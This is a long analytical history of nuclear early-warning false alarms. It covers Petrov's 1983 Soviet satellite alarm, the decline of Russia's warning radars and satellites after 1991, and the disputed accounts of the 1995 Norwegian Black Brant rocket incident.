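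Odom puts the predicted impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. If he is right, the missile would have landed in the Pacific, and it's odd that this didn't reassure anyone. He may have confused the impact point with the launch point, which the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) places off Oregon.

Nobody was sure at first what the radar had detected. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) reported that a falling Soviet space object was possible but looked "less probable" after further investigation, partly because the software should have distinguished such objects from missiles. He added that the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater stated without reservation that it was a rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth.

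The senators are probably right. They had a year of further work to draw on, and weeks before the alarm a radar in North Dakota had reported a high-confidence track that turned out to be a decaying space object. But they don't explain what overcame the investigators' doubts.

In Odom's account, a second radar that detected nothing helped to stop the alarm. This is a weaker check than dual phenomenology, because both sensors used the same physics. If a rocket body was falling past Oregon, another radar in a good position could have detected it too, which would have seemed to confirm the missile. An infrared satellite would have been a better check, since an old rocket body has no burning motor, and any heat it gives off while burning up in the atmosphere differs from that of a rising missile. Odom doesn't mention the satellites, which should have detected a real missile before any radar did.

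The term "high confidence" is also ambiguous. In Marsh's description, NORAD's commander has high confidence once a second sensor has detected the missile, but at Mount Hebo a single radar was enough. Perhaps NORAD only meant that the radar was working properly. A radar tracking space debris could be working properly, but someone woken at four in the morning could easily take "high confidence" to mean that a missile was on its way.

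Odom was comforted that the White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly. But he realized they would have had only uncertain data, on which "no confident decision could have been made".

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite control centre reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it reported several more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment. But the operators could also check the picture from the satellite's sensor, which did not confirm a launch, so Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system could not yet be trusted.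 These judgements correspond to the three probabilities used in Bayes' rule: the chance of an attack, the chance that an attack would produce this signal, and the chance of the signal without an attack. A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Later accounts usually attribute the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

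No radar confirmed the alarm, but none could have in those first minutes, because the Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and a missile from the United States would have come over their horizon only late in its flight. Petrov could therefore conclude almost nothing from the lack of a radar detection, though it would have become strong evidence if the alarm had lasted another quarter of an hour. The alarm had apparently already gone to the General Staff automatically. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Russian missile crews have twice come close to launching since the late 1970s, presumably counting this night. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting. Podvig seems more likely to be right, because satellite alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and at most the General Staff would have sought the preliminary command, which could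 not launch anything.

### Waiting for the radar

Radar confirmation takes time. Marsh assumes that a satellite detects a missile two minutes after launch, that the system needs another 30 seconds to evaluate the signal, and that a radar detects the missile three to seven minutes after that.

| | Flight time | Left after radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 30 minutes | 20.5 to 24.5 minutes |
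| Submarine missile from about 1,000 miles | 12 minutes | 2.5 to 6.5 minutes |

The figures for ICBMs look optimistic. The National Security Archive says the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and BMEWS about 15, so an officer who wanted confirmation from the BMEWS radar at Thule might have to wait ten minutes or more.

For a submarine missile, waiting for the second sensor could use up all the time leaders have to respond before it lands. A missile fired from closer to the coast would leave even less time, and one on a low path would stay below the radar's horizon for longer, so dual phenomenology works worst against the missiles that could arrive soonest. Hart and Goldwater add that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the attack might remove the second sensor before it had reported anything.

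In a crisis, the American rules apparently let officers save time by accepting one sensor instead of two. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command. He wrote in 1993 that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning reports that an adversary was preparing for war. Positive indications from any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence could supply one indication and a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the other.

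If the chance of attack is 1 in 100 per day, as assumed earlier for October 1962, an alarm from the hypothetical radar would be real about 74 per cent of the time. That figure depends heavily on the daily chance, which nobody can measure. It also holds only if the radar makes no more mistakes than usual, unlike the improvised radars of 1962. Intelligence reports can't confirm that a missile is in the air, because they can show at most that someone might launch one.

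Blair describes a more worrying rule. NORAD feared that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so during a crisis it would treat the loss of one to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. Taken literally, the two rules mean that international tension and the loss of a sensor could together produce a high-confidence warning, even if nothing had detected a missile. A breakdown during a crisis, like that of November 1961, would have been dangerous under such rules. Officers might well have refused to apply them so mechanically, but the rules themselves would not have stopped anyone from mistaking a breakdown for an attack.

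A country can also lose its second kind of sensor without being attacked, as Russia did for a time when it lost satellites and radars after the Soviet collapse.

### What is known about the rules in 2025 and 2026?

Much of the public detail about the American system is old. Marsh's timings date from 1985, Blair's description of NORAD's rules from 1993, and Strategic Command's warning instruction from 2011. Based on these documents, the United States probably still wants two kinds of sensor to agree, since its reasons haven't changed. The documents don't show whether NORAD still counts intelligence as equal to a sensor, or how it would treat a lost radar in a crisis.

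Russia has published its conditions for using nuclear weapons, but not its rules for confirming an attack. In the passage Podvig quotes from its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use them after the "receipt of reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies, but doesn't define reliable data. Podvig thinks basic Russian procedure has probably stayed much as it was in Soviet times, when the General Staff normally waited for explosions. He also thinks the doctrine may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

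Russia's warning system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 2001 book edited by Podvig and quoted by Barrett and colleagues. In that case, the system may use stricter criteria to identify targets and track them for longer. Allowing a warning from radar alone makes sense for a country whose satellites cannot detect every launch, but longer tracking by one radar would not have revealed the mistake at Mount Hebo if the software took the rocket body for a missile.

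In 2024 Russia extended the doctrine to cover reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", a phrase that includes aircraft. Satellites designed to detect the flame of a large rocket are much less useful for detecting aircraft and cruise missiles, so Russian officers would need another way to confirm what their radars had detected.

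## What state was Russia's warning system in after the Soviet collapse?

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, five of the eight sites with working early-warning radars were outside Russia, but most of the equipment kept working for several years. The satellites did not begin to fail in numbers until late 1996, and Russia kept its radar in Latvia until 1998. The system was therefore in much better condition when it detected the Norwegian rocket in January 1995 than it was by the end of the decade, when people worried about it.

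### Radars on foreign soil

Podvig's history of the system describes what stood at each foreign site and what became of it up to 2002.

| Country | Site | Working in 1991 | Unfinished in 1991 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Skrunda | Older radars | Large new radar | Latvia demolished the new one; Russia closed the old ones in 1998 |
| Ukraine | Mukachevo, Sevastopol | An older radar at each | Large new radar at Mukachevo | Work at Mukachevo never resumed; Russia ended the data agreement in 2008 |
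| Azerbaijan | Gabala | Large new radar | None | Long legal disputes; Russia left in 2012 |
| Kazakhstan | Balkhash | Older radars | Large new radar | The old radars stayed in use; nobody finished the new one |
| Belarus | Baranovichi | None | Radar facing western Europe | Work resumed in March 1999; in operation by 2005 |

Skrunda was the most serious loss. An agreement of 30 April 1994 let Russia run the old radars there until 31 August 1998, so they were still covering the North Atlantic in January 1995. Russia had until 29 February 2000 to remove them and finished by October 1999. Latvia blew up the unfinished building on 4 May 1995. A table in the same history gives the year as 1994, but the May 1995 date comes from a newspaper report of that day.

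After 1998 the radar of Moscow's missile defences took over part of Skrunda's job. Because it is so far inland, it would detect a missile from the North Atlantic two to four minutes later than Skrunda would have. A submarine-launched missile takes only 17 to 22 minutes to reach Moscow.

The gap to the north-east was older. The Soviet Union had started building a radar near Yeniseysk, in Siberia, to close it, but the United States objected that the site broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which required such radars to be on the edge of the country. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar. Podvig thought the gap hardly mattered, because the only American missiles that could use it were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which could not destroy Russian missile silos. That reason did not hold for long, because, as Forden, Podvig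 and Postol (2000) point out in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the US Navy was due to give four Pacific submarines the larger and more accurate Trident II from 2000. They estimated that an attack from the Pacific could destroy Moscow without warning.

### How many satellites did Russia need?

The main Soviet warning satellites flew in long, narrow orbits that carried them nearly 40,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there they looked across the edge of the Earth, where a missile rising from the American interior would show up against black space. Each satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day, so continuous watch needed at least:

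24 ÷ 6 = 4 satellites

A full set had nine satellites, so a little over two were in position at any moment (9 × 6 hours ÷ 24 = 2.25). The overlap guarded against glare, because sunlight that blinds one satellite usually misses another at a different angle. From 1984, an additional satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, gave a continuous second view. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, puts the practical minimum at five satellites and the full system at ten.

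Judging by the launch dates and lifetimes in Podvig's history, satellites filled all nine places in the constellation in January 1995, and several more were in geostationary orbit. The decline began in November 1996, when the main geostationary satellite stopped correcting its position. By March 1998 only three of the nine places had working satellites, supported by one geostationary satellite.

Estimates of how long the American missile fields went unwatched each day varied. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998), a study for the US Senate, gave a best-case estimate for September 1998. *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*, a web page from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, the Moscow institute where Podvig worked, collected later press claims.

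| Estimate | Period | Hours a day without a view |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | September 1998 | More than 7 |
| Podvig, in the Washington Post | February 1999 | Almost 7, in two periods |
| *Novyye Izvestiya*, a Moscow newspaper | June 1999 | Nearly 9 |
| Podvig's history | March to December 1999 | Almost 5 |

Three satellites with six hours each can cover at most 18 hours a day, so a gap of five to seven hours is about right and nine looks too high. The Budget Office agrees with Podvig partly by luck. It counted six satellites, including five launched between 1993 and 1995, but according to Podvig's list all five had failed by June 1998. It also left out two working satellites launched in 1997.

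The February 1999 figure also needs a correction, which Podvig himself made at the time. It described only the satellites in the long orbits. A geostationary satellite was still watching the missile fields, so Russia was not yet blind for any part of the day. It became so when that satellite stopped working in March, and it stayed so until a launch on 27 December restored the fourth satellite. (Asked about the hours, a Russian general said that if he answered he would be giving his next interview from a jail in Siberia.)

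On 10 May 2001 a fire at the control station south-west of Moscow cut contact with all four satellites. Only one of them ever returned to service, and Podvig writes that Russia had no warning from space for almost four months. The two episodes add up roughly as follows:

1999: 270 days × 5 hours = 1,350 hours

2001: 120 days × 24 hours = 2,880 hours

Forden and colleagues wrote in March 2000 that Russia was effectively blind to an attack from the continental United States. They were nearly right. The December launch had in principle already closed that gap, but with only one satellite in position at a time, sunlight or a single fault could reopen it.

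### The oceans

Soviet planners had chosen not to have the first satellites detect submarine missile launches, because they did not think those missiles alone could threaten the Soviet strategic forces. A second generation was meant to detect launches at sea by looking straight down at the Earth. Podvig thinks two of these satellites, both in orbit by the end of 1992, could detect launches in the Atlantic. One stopped working in November 1996 and the other in June 1999.

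It is unclear how much of the Atlantic the satellites covered. Forden and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which Russian satellites sent data to the ground, that each had a field of view of 15 to 20 square degrees. The Earth's disc covers about 240 square degrees when seen from geostationary orbit, so each satellite could watch only 6 to 8 per cent of it at once. The Pacific had no such coverage, because a satellite above it would have been out of contact with the control station near Moscow. Russia reportedly finished a second station in the Far East in 1998 but had not placed a satellite over the Pacific by 2002.

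In January 1995, Russia could watch the American missile fields well and the Atlantic partly, using Skrunda and perhaps two satellites. It could not watch the Pacific approach. Only the Pacific gap, the patchy coverage of the oceans and the unfinished radars could have affected how it handled the Norwegian rocket, because the hours without coverage of the missile fields came later.

### Would repairs have made things safer?

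Forden and colleagues argued that the gaps raised the risk of a mistaken launch, because leaders need working sensors to dismiss an alarm as well as to raise one. In November 1979, when simulated data set off the American system, officers checked the raw satellite data and found no launches. A Russian officer with a radar alarm and no satellite in position could not make that check. In a paper for the Cato Institute in 2001, Forden counted four false alerts in twenty years and credited satellites with ending three of them. (A satellite caused the other, in 1983.)

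How useful that check is depends on the political situation. The hypothetical radar described earlier detects four attacks in five. If it raises an alarm and a satellite with the same detection rate picks up nothing, the odds of a real attack fall to a fifth of what they were after the radar alarm alone.

| Chance of attack | Radar alarm, no satellite in position | Radar alarm, satellite detects nothing |
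|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per year | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100 per day | 74% | 37% |

In a calm year, the alarm is almost certainly false with or without the satellite. In a crisis, the satellite makes a large difference. If a satellite that could detect 99 attacks in 100 showed no launch, the probability of a real attack would fall from 74 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Podvig co-wrote the 2000 article, but within a few years he was arguing nearly the opposite. In his account, Soviet commanders learned to distrust the system's alarms because of its gaps, and they planned to keep their command structure alive through an attack instead of firing at once. The decay after 1996 was gradual, and the Russian military knew about each failure. He thinks a loss of coverage would raise the risk only if it was sudden and unexpected, or if officers discovered it during an attack. He argues that repairs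 would add new parts to a complicated system and make people more willing to believe it. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, a short version of the argument published by CISAC, the Stanford research centre where he then worked, concludes that fixing the system would increase the danger of an accidental launch.

He applied the same reasoning to the United States, whose operators might be less likely to question a false alarm because their system was so good.

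Petrov's distrust of the new Soviet satellites in September 1983 supports this argument. The Congressional Budget Office had also acknowledged part of it, citing Sagan's finding that adding warning sensors can create new ways for the system to fail.

But Podvig also writes that launch on warning would become the main Soviet option in a serious crisis, when officers had other reasons to expect an attack. In the table, the missing satellite matters most in that situation. Podvig may well be right that the decay added little danger in the 1990s, when relations were fairly good and an unexpected alarm would have met a lot of scepticism. It is much less clear that the scepticism would survive a crisis, and on that point Forden and colleagues have the better argument. Nobody outside the Russian General Staff can check either view against its procedures.

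### Cheap data, expensive satellites

The proposed repairs varied widely in cost. Forden and colleagues report that sending filtered American satellite data to Moscow over a dedicated line would have cost about $5 million over five years. Russia also had seven finished warning satellites that it could not or would not launch. Putting them into orbit would have cost about $200 million and filled the gap over the missile fields but not the oceans. Building and launching three new geostationary satellites might have cost as much as $1.3 billion at American prices.

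The United States offered to help with radars in Siberia and Azerbaijan, but both faced south, away from the gaps that worried Forden and colleagues. Some Russians suspected that the Americans mainly wanted to study Russia's weaknesses.

The one idea both governments tried was a joint warning centre, where officers from each side could look at the other's data. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a permanent centre in September 1998, but it could not be ready before the year 2000, when some people feared that the date change in computers would cause false warnings. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reports that Russia therefore accepted an American proposal for a temporary centre. A Pentagon official said there was no danger of an accidental launch, only of a false alert. Russian and American officers kept watch together in Colorado over the New Year.

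In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The center never opened. The two governments disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and political interest faded.

Forden and Podvig disagreed about repairs but had similar doubts about this centre. In a Cato Institute paper, Forden called it inherently ineffective because the Russians might not believe American data. Podvig thought it would probably have helped to explain the Norwegian rocket, but that in a serious crisis each side would have reason to doubt the other. A centre could still be useful for accidents in quiet times, though by the arithmetic above, officers can most safely dismiss alarms at those times.

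### The system in 2026

In 2003 Podvig thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to warn it of a missile attack. He was too pessimistic. Russia has since built a series of modern radars, the Voronezh class, on its own territory, including sites near St Petersburg, Kaliningrad, Armavir, Orsk and Irkutsk. Another stands near Yeniseysk, where the missile-defence treaty had stopped the Soviet Union from building. (The United States left that treaty in 2002.)

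The satellites have not recovered in the same way. Hendrickx's *EKS* dates the announcement of a new satellite system to 1999 and its main contract to March 2002. The last of the old satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia had none until the first of the new type, called Tundra, went up that November. Russia plans to have ten and had launched six by March 2025, three of which still seemed to be working.

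Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth's surface, not only along its edge. RussianSpaceWeb adds that they can reportedly track a missile to its target, which would save about a minute by removing the need for radar support. It also says that satellites and radars working together would make fewer errors. Russia can't get both benefits in the same alarm, because using the saved minute means not waiting for the radar.

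At the end of 2025 Podvig concluded from orbital data that only one satellite, launched in November 2021, was still working, because the others had stopped correcting their orbits. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported his finding and gave four as the minimum for the system to function. For the old satellites, an end to orbit corrections was a reliable sign of failure, because they lost their view of the missile fields if they drifted. A satellite that can look straight down can drift further without losing that view, and within days Podvig allowed that it might be too early to conclude that the others had failed. Russia therefore probably entered 2026 with between one and three working satellites, too few for a reliable continuous watch.

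Most reports of Ukrainian attacks on Russian radars concern air defence radars, which are not part of the network that watches for a nuclear attack. The Insider's *Ukrainian military reports strikes on Mi-28 and Mi-17 helicopters in Voronezh Region* (2026) relays a Ukrainian claim to have destroyed a mobile Nebo-M radar that April, about 100 kilometres from the border. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) describes strikes in November on radars that protected the Baltic port of Ust-Luga. Losing these radars makes it harder for Russia to shoot down drones and aircraft.

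Ukrainian drones have hit that network too. In May 2024 they damaged the Voronezh radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Ukrainian sources claimed an attack on the one at Orsk a few days later. Armavir faces south, away from the route that American land-based missiles would take. The loss was sudden, the kind Podvig considered dangerous, but Russian commanders could at least tell what had caused it. If they lost a northern radar without explanation during a crisis with the United States, they would find that much harder to judge.

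## What happened in Russia when the Norwegian rocket rose in January 1995?

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, in northern Norway. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the crew reported an unidentified missile. The rocket came down in the Arctic 24 minutes after take-off. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had followed its flight with his nuclear briefcase, which he had never used before. His claim, which may well be untrue, made this one of the best-known false alarms.

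### A rocket for the ion fountain

The rocket was a Canadian-built Black Brant XII with four solid-fuel stages. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins (1995) in the Independent article *How Boris saved the Kremlin*. The Andøya range had launched 606 research rockets before it, and this was the largest.

The scientists needed a large rocket to fly through the cleft ion fountain, a stream of charged particles that rises into space from the sunlit side of the upper atmosphere. Satellite measurements had revealed the fountain ten years earlier, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. *SCIFER* (Arnoldy, Lynch and colleagues, 1996) reports that the rocket crossed it at about 1,400 kilometres, between the altitudes that earlier satellites had studied. The rocket peaked at about 1,450 kilometres.

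The experiment also required the rocket to fly north over the Svalbard archipelago. Most accounts say, somewhat loosely, that it fell near Spitsbergen, Svalbard's largest island. Higgins says the rocket travelled 1,500 kilometres, which would put the landing at least 300 kilometres beyond Spitsbergen's north coast. NASA says the payload hit the polar ice cap.

### The notice from Oslo

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a letter announcing three launches between 15 January and 10 February, on mornings when conditions suited the scientists. Norway also posted a notice for airlines and air traffic controllers. On the day of the launch it broadcast the time and place to ships by radio, and a Russian scientist was at the range that morning.

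The letter described the Black Brant XII as a four-stage rocket and listed the impact area of each stage, but it did not give the rocket's size or the height it would reach. To work out that the launch was unusual, an officer would have had to plot the last impact area on a map and see that it was about 1,800 kilometres from the range.

Russian officials soon confirmed that Norway had given notice, so the Nuclear Museum, an American history website, must be wrong when it writes that the message never reached them. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, says more cautiously that the information got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile force's command centre.

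Yury Fokin, the Russian Foreign Ministry official responsible for the region, said his ministry had passed the announcement to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. But an unnamed Russian general later told reporters that the Foreign Ministry had told the sailors and not the military, because Norway's letter had mentioned seagoing traffic and the ministry had taken it literally.

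Fokin was defending his own ministry, but he gave dates that the Defence Ministry could have denied, and it declined to comment. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said soon after the launch that they had not been informed. It seems most likely that both men told the truth and that, within the Defence Ministry, the notice was never passed from the office that received it to the radar forces. But someone in the warning system may have seen the notice and expected another small rocket like the previous 606.

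### What the radar detected

The rocket came into view of the radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, roughly 700 kilometres east of Andøya. Russia has never released the radar's data, so Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the crew would have seen by comparing the rocket's flight with that of a Trident submarine missile.

The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the missile. The fourth stage, higher still, was moving like a Trident powered by its second stage. The Black Brant then shed its nose cone at about the same speed and altitude as a Trident would.

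The radar could measure only positions and speeds, so the four-stage research rocket looked like a three-stage missile partway through its launch. Forden and colleagues think the Russian computers were almost certainly programmed to sound an alarm when they detected this combination.

The reported launch site should have suggested that the rocket was not a Trident, which an American submarine would have fired from the sea. According to Sokolov, the duty officer reported a ballistic missile that had started "from the Norwegian territory". But the radar had not seen the launch and could only estimate the starting point by extending the rocket's path backwards. Andøya is on the coast, so a small error would have moved the estimate offshore.

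Sokolov also said that on a more efficient path the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he called the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so a missile with that range could have reached it easily.

Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, said three tracking stations had followed the rocket. Because the rocket was real, extra stations could only have measured its path more accurately.

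### Why worry about one missile?

Nobody would try to disarm Russia with a single missile, but one missile could precede a larger attack. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere strips electrons from the air below, and the charged air absorbs and bends radio waves. The effect is similar to the shortwave blackout of May 1967 but much stronger. A radar looking through that region might detect nothing for some time, during which an attacker could send the main force.

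According to Forden and colleagues, the Black Brant crossed the path that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident flying in the same direction with several warheads could have set off a pattern of explosions in that path.

Some accounts describe a different fear, that the lone missile would disable Russia's command system with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that damages electrical equipment. The two fears are easy to confuse because one explosion could both blind Russia's radars, which would hide an attack, and produce a pulse that might prevent Russia from ordering a response.

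The blinding scenario made sense only if a large attack was under way or about to begin, but on 25 January Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and detected no launches. Forden and colleagues write that the absence of launches would have puzzled even the most committed Cold Warrior. The satellites could not rule out a launch from submarines, because they covered the oceans poorly or not at all.

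### Where would it land?

A radar can predict where a coasting missile will land from two measured positions, but measurement errors make the early predictions poor. Suppose each position is wrong by about 5 kilometres. The distance between two positions will then be wrong by about 7 kilometres, and the error grows over the rest of the flight, which was a little over 21 minutes (1,300 seconds) for the Black Brant. If the radar measures the positions a minute apart, the error in the impact point is roughly:

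(7 km ÷ 60 s) × 1,240 s ≈ 145 km

| Time between the two measurements | Flight time left | Error in predicted impact point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,290 seconds | 900 km |
| 1 minute | 1,240 seconds | 145 km |
| 3 minutes | 1,120 seconds | 45 km |

The 5-kilometre error is invented, and a real radar would do better by averaging many measurements. The rocket was going to land about 1,600 kilometres from the Kola Peninsula and much further from Moscow. Even the ten-second prediction would probably have placed the landing point away from Russia, and after a minute there would have been very little doubt.

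However, the calculation assumes that no motor fires again. The Black Brant's last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, but the rocket looked like a Trident with a third stage still to fire. To hit Moscow instead of the Arctic, it would have had to change its velocity by more than 2 kilometres a second. No measurement error could hide a difference that large, but another motor might supply it. A Trident burns all three stages in roughly three minutes, so after a few minutes without any acceleration, the crew could be confident that Russia was not the target.

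That fits what officers at the warning station told the journalist Viktor Litovkin, who interviewed them for Izvestia in 1997. They said they had quickly worked out that the rocket posed no danger, because it was heading for Spitsbergen. This conflicts with *a close call*, a page from the American television series Frontline, in which the objects seemed to be flying towards Moscow. That could have been true for the first few moments at most.

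The rocket's impact point could not rule out a blinding explosion, because a warhead could have blinded Russia's radars without reaching Russia. It could have done so by exploding over the Arctic Ocean, between the radars and the missiles they were meant to detect. The Moscow newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta nevertheless wrote in 2018 that the missile could not have blinded the tracking systems because it was not approaching Russian territory.

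The crew could only keep tracking the object and see whether it exploded. This may be why, as Forden and colleagues report, the Russians followed it for roughly ten minutes and ended the alert when it was near its highest point. The timing is plausible, because a rocket that climbs to 1,450 kilometres takes about 12 minutes to get there, and the radar would have missed the first minute or two.

### The shoot-down that never happened

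The rocket took off at 9:24 a.m. Moscow time, and a Russian air defence source put its landing at 9:48. The public heard nothing until the afternoon. At 4:15 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe*, a military source telephoned Interfax, a Russian news agency, and said that Russian forces had intercepted a combat missile from northern Europe after it entered Russian airspace.

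Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have done this. But Interfax considered the man well placed and published the story. Currency traders bought dollars, and a Norwegian bank called the director of the Andøya range to ask whether he was responsible. About 50 minutes later Interfax quoted another source, who said the missile had come from Norway and that its path had shown it would land outside Russia.

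By then the incident seemed to be a misunderstanding between a journalist and his source, but Yeltsin revived the story the next day, 26 January, at the start of a trip to Lipetsk. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quotes him as saying that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, reached the defence minister and the generals at once, and followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He suggested that somebody had perhaps decided to test Russia because the media kept calling its army weak.

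Interfax carried the story within seven hours of the launch, the president discussed it publicly the next day, and the Moscow newspaper Kommersant analysed his motives on 27 January. Some later accounts wrongly claim that the news took a week to appear. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, makes the claim on a history page, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) repeats it.

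The president was boasting about the incident within about a day. The mistaken claim of a week's silence matters because it suggests that the government tried to hide a narrow escape.

### Did the alarm reach Yeltsin during the flight?

The best-known dramatic account is David Hoffman's in the Washington Post of 15 March 1998, which Roberts (1998) had printed in the Congressional Record during *NATO Expansion*, a speech in the US Senate. Hoffman wrote that the episode "may have been" among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Peter Pry, a former CIA official whose book *War Scare* came out the following year, called it the single most dangerous moment, without qualification. He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat.

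Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many of the rival versions, including one by Nikolai Sokov, a diplomat who had left the Russian Foreign Ministry in 1992. Hoffman quotes Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer. Bruce Blair, who had studied the command system, gave his account in a Frontline interview, *bruce blair*.

| Source | Did the alarm reach Yeltsin during the flight? | Did nuclear forces go on alert? |
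|---|---|---|
| Yeltsin | Yes, and he used the briefcase | Not mentioned |
| Devyanin | Yes, it set off all three briefcases | The command network went into "combat mode" |
| Sokov | It reached his briefcase automatically | Reportedly not the launch crews |
| Blair | Yes, in an emergency conference | Some orders to raise readiness |
| Litovkin's officers | They saw no need for extraordinary action | No need for it |
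| Podvig | Highly unlikely | No sign of a preliminary command |

Devyanin gives the most detailed account. He said the radar crew could be reprimanded for a false alarm but were also afraid of missing a real missile. They remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination to a general on duty, who also preferred to pass the alarm up rather than take the blame for a disaster.

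From there, in Devyanin's account, the alarm entered the General Staff's secure communications network and set off the briefcases of Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Kolesnikov. The three men talked by telephone and followed the flight on their terminals. (The briefcase, or Cheget, can send only permission to launch. The General Staff controls the launch orders themselves.)

Devyanin knew how the equipment worked, but Hoffman doesn't explain how Devyanin knew what it had done that morning. Devyanin may partly have been describing what it was designed to do.

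One of Podvig's two reasons for doubting that the briefcases were involved is the procedure for passing on alarms. The Russian system grades its alarms, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Podvig thinks that an alarm for a massive launch may go to the General Staff automatically, while officers at lower command posts may have to confirm other alarms before passing them on. One rocket heading for the Arctic would presumably have been in the lowest grade. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably got as far as the command centre of the early-warning army.

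Podvig also doubts the story because, he says, nobody who knew the system and had no stake in the story confirmed that the terminals were activated on 25 January. He cites evidence that Yeltsin was shown how the briefcase worked the day after the launch. If so, Yeltsin may have turned that demonstration into a story about the day before.

The evidence for the demonstration is a message that Bruce Blair sent Podvig in January 2014. Yet Blair had told Frontline years earlier that the General Staff activated the briefcases during the flight. Perhaps he had learned more in the meantime. If so, his interview is weak evidence for activation during the flight, but one private message is also weak evidence for the demonstration. The demonstration would also have had to take place early on 26 January to inspire the story, because Yeltsin was already talking about the briefcase at the start of his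 trip that day.

Yeltsin was not a reliable witness. In the same remarks, he said the Norwegians had not expected Russia to spot the rocket because it was "not so big", but it was the largest they had ever launched from Andøya, and its transmitters sent data throughout the flight. He was right that officers could have worked out its destination very quickly, but that would have made an emergency conference with the president less necessary.

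The false report of an interception is also weak evidence against his version. If the country's leaders had watched the rocket fall harmlessly into the Arctic before ten in the morning, a well-placed officer would probably not have claimed that afternoon that Russia had shot it down. But only a few people would have known about a secret conference, and the officer may not have been one of them.

Sokov's version could reconcile some of these accounts, since a signal could have reached the briefcase automatically and lapsed a few minutes later without anyone consulting the president. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015), by the physicist Theodore Postol, states more firmly that the military called Yeltsin and kept him informed until the rocket reached its highest point. Postol gives no source for this in that passage.

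Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase while the rocket was in the air. The main evidence that he did is his own statement and Devyanin's account, and Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate. Only the Russian records could show for certain whether he used it.

### Did Russian forces prepare to launch?

The evidence that Russia alerted its forces is weaker still. Hoffman reports a heightened level of alert throughout the strategic forces, based partly on testimony to the US Congress. He quotes some of that testimony, in which the former CIA director James Woolsey described "not a full strategic alert, but, at least, a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". That could mean little more than officers asking each other questions. Woolsey had left the CIA about two weeks before the launch, so his knowledge may have been second-hand.

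Blair thought that the strategic forces did receive some orders to increase their readiness. But Russia did not take the stronger steps that he said it would have taken if its leaders had believed the attack was real, such as moving mobile missiles out of their garages and bringing warheads to the bombers.

Frontline's *a close call* tells a far more frightening story, in which submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat and commanders waited four minutes for a launch order. The page names no source for these details, and its timing is wrong. It says the mysterious objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. The spent third stage may have come down around then, but the payload, which was the object that worried the Russians, was still climbing and had most of its flight ahead of it.

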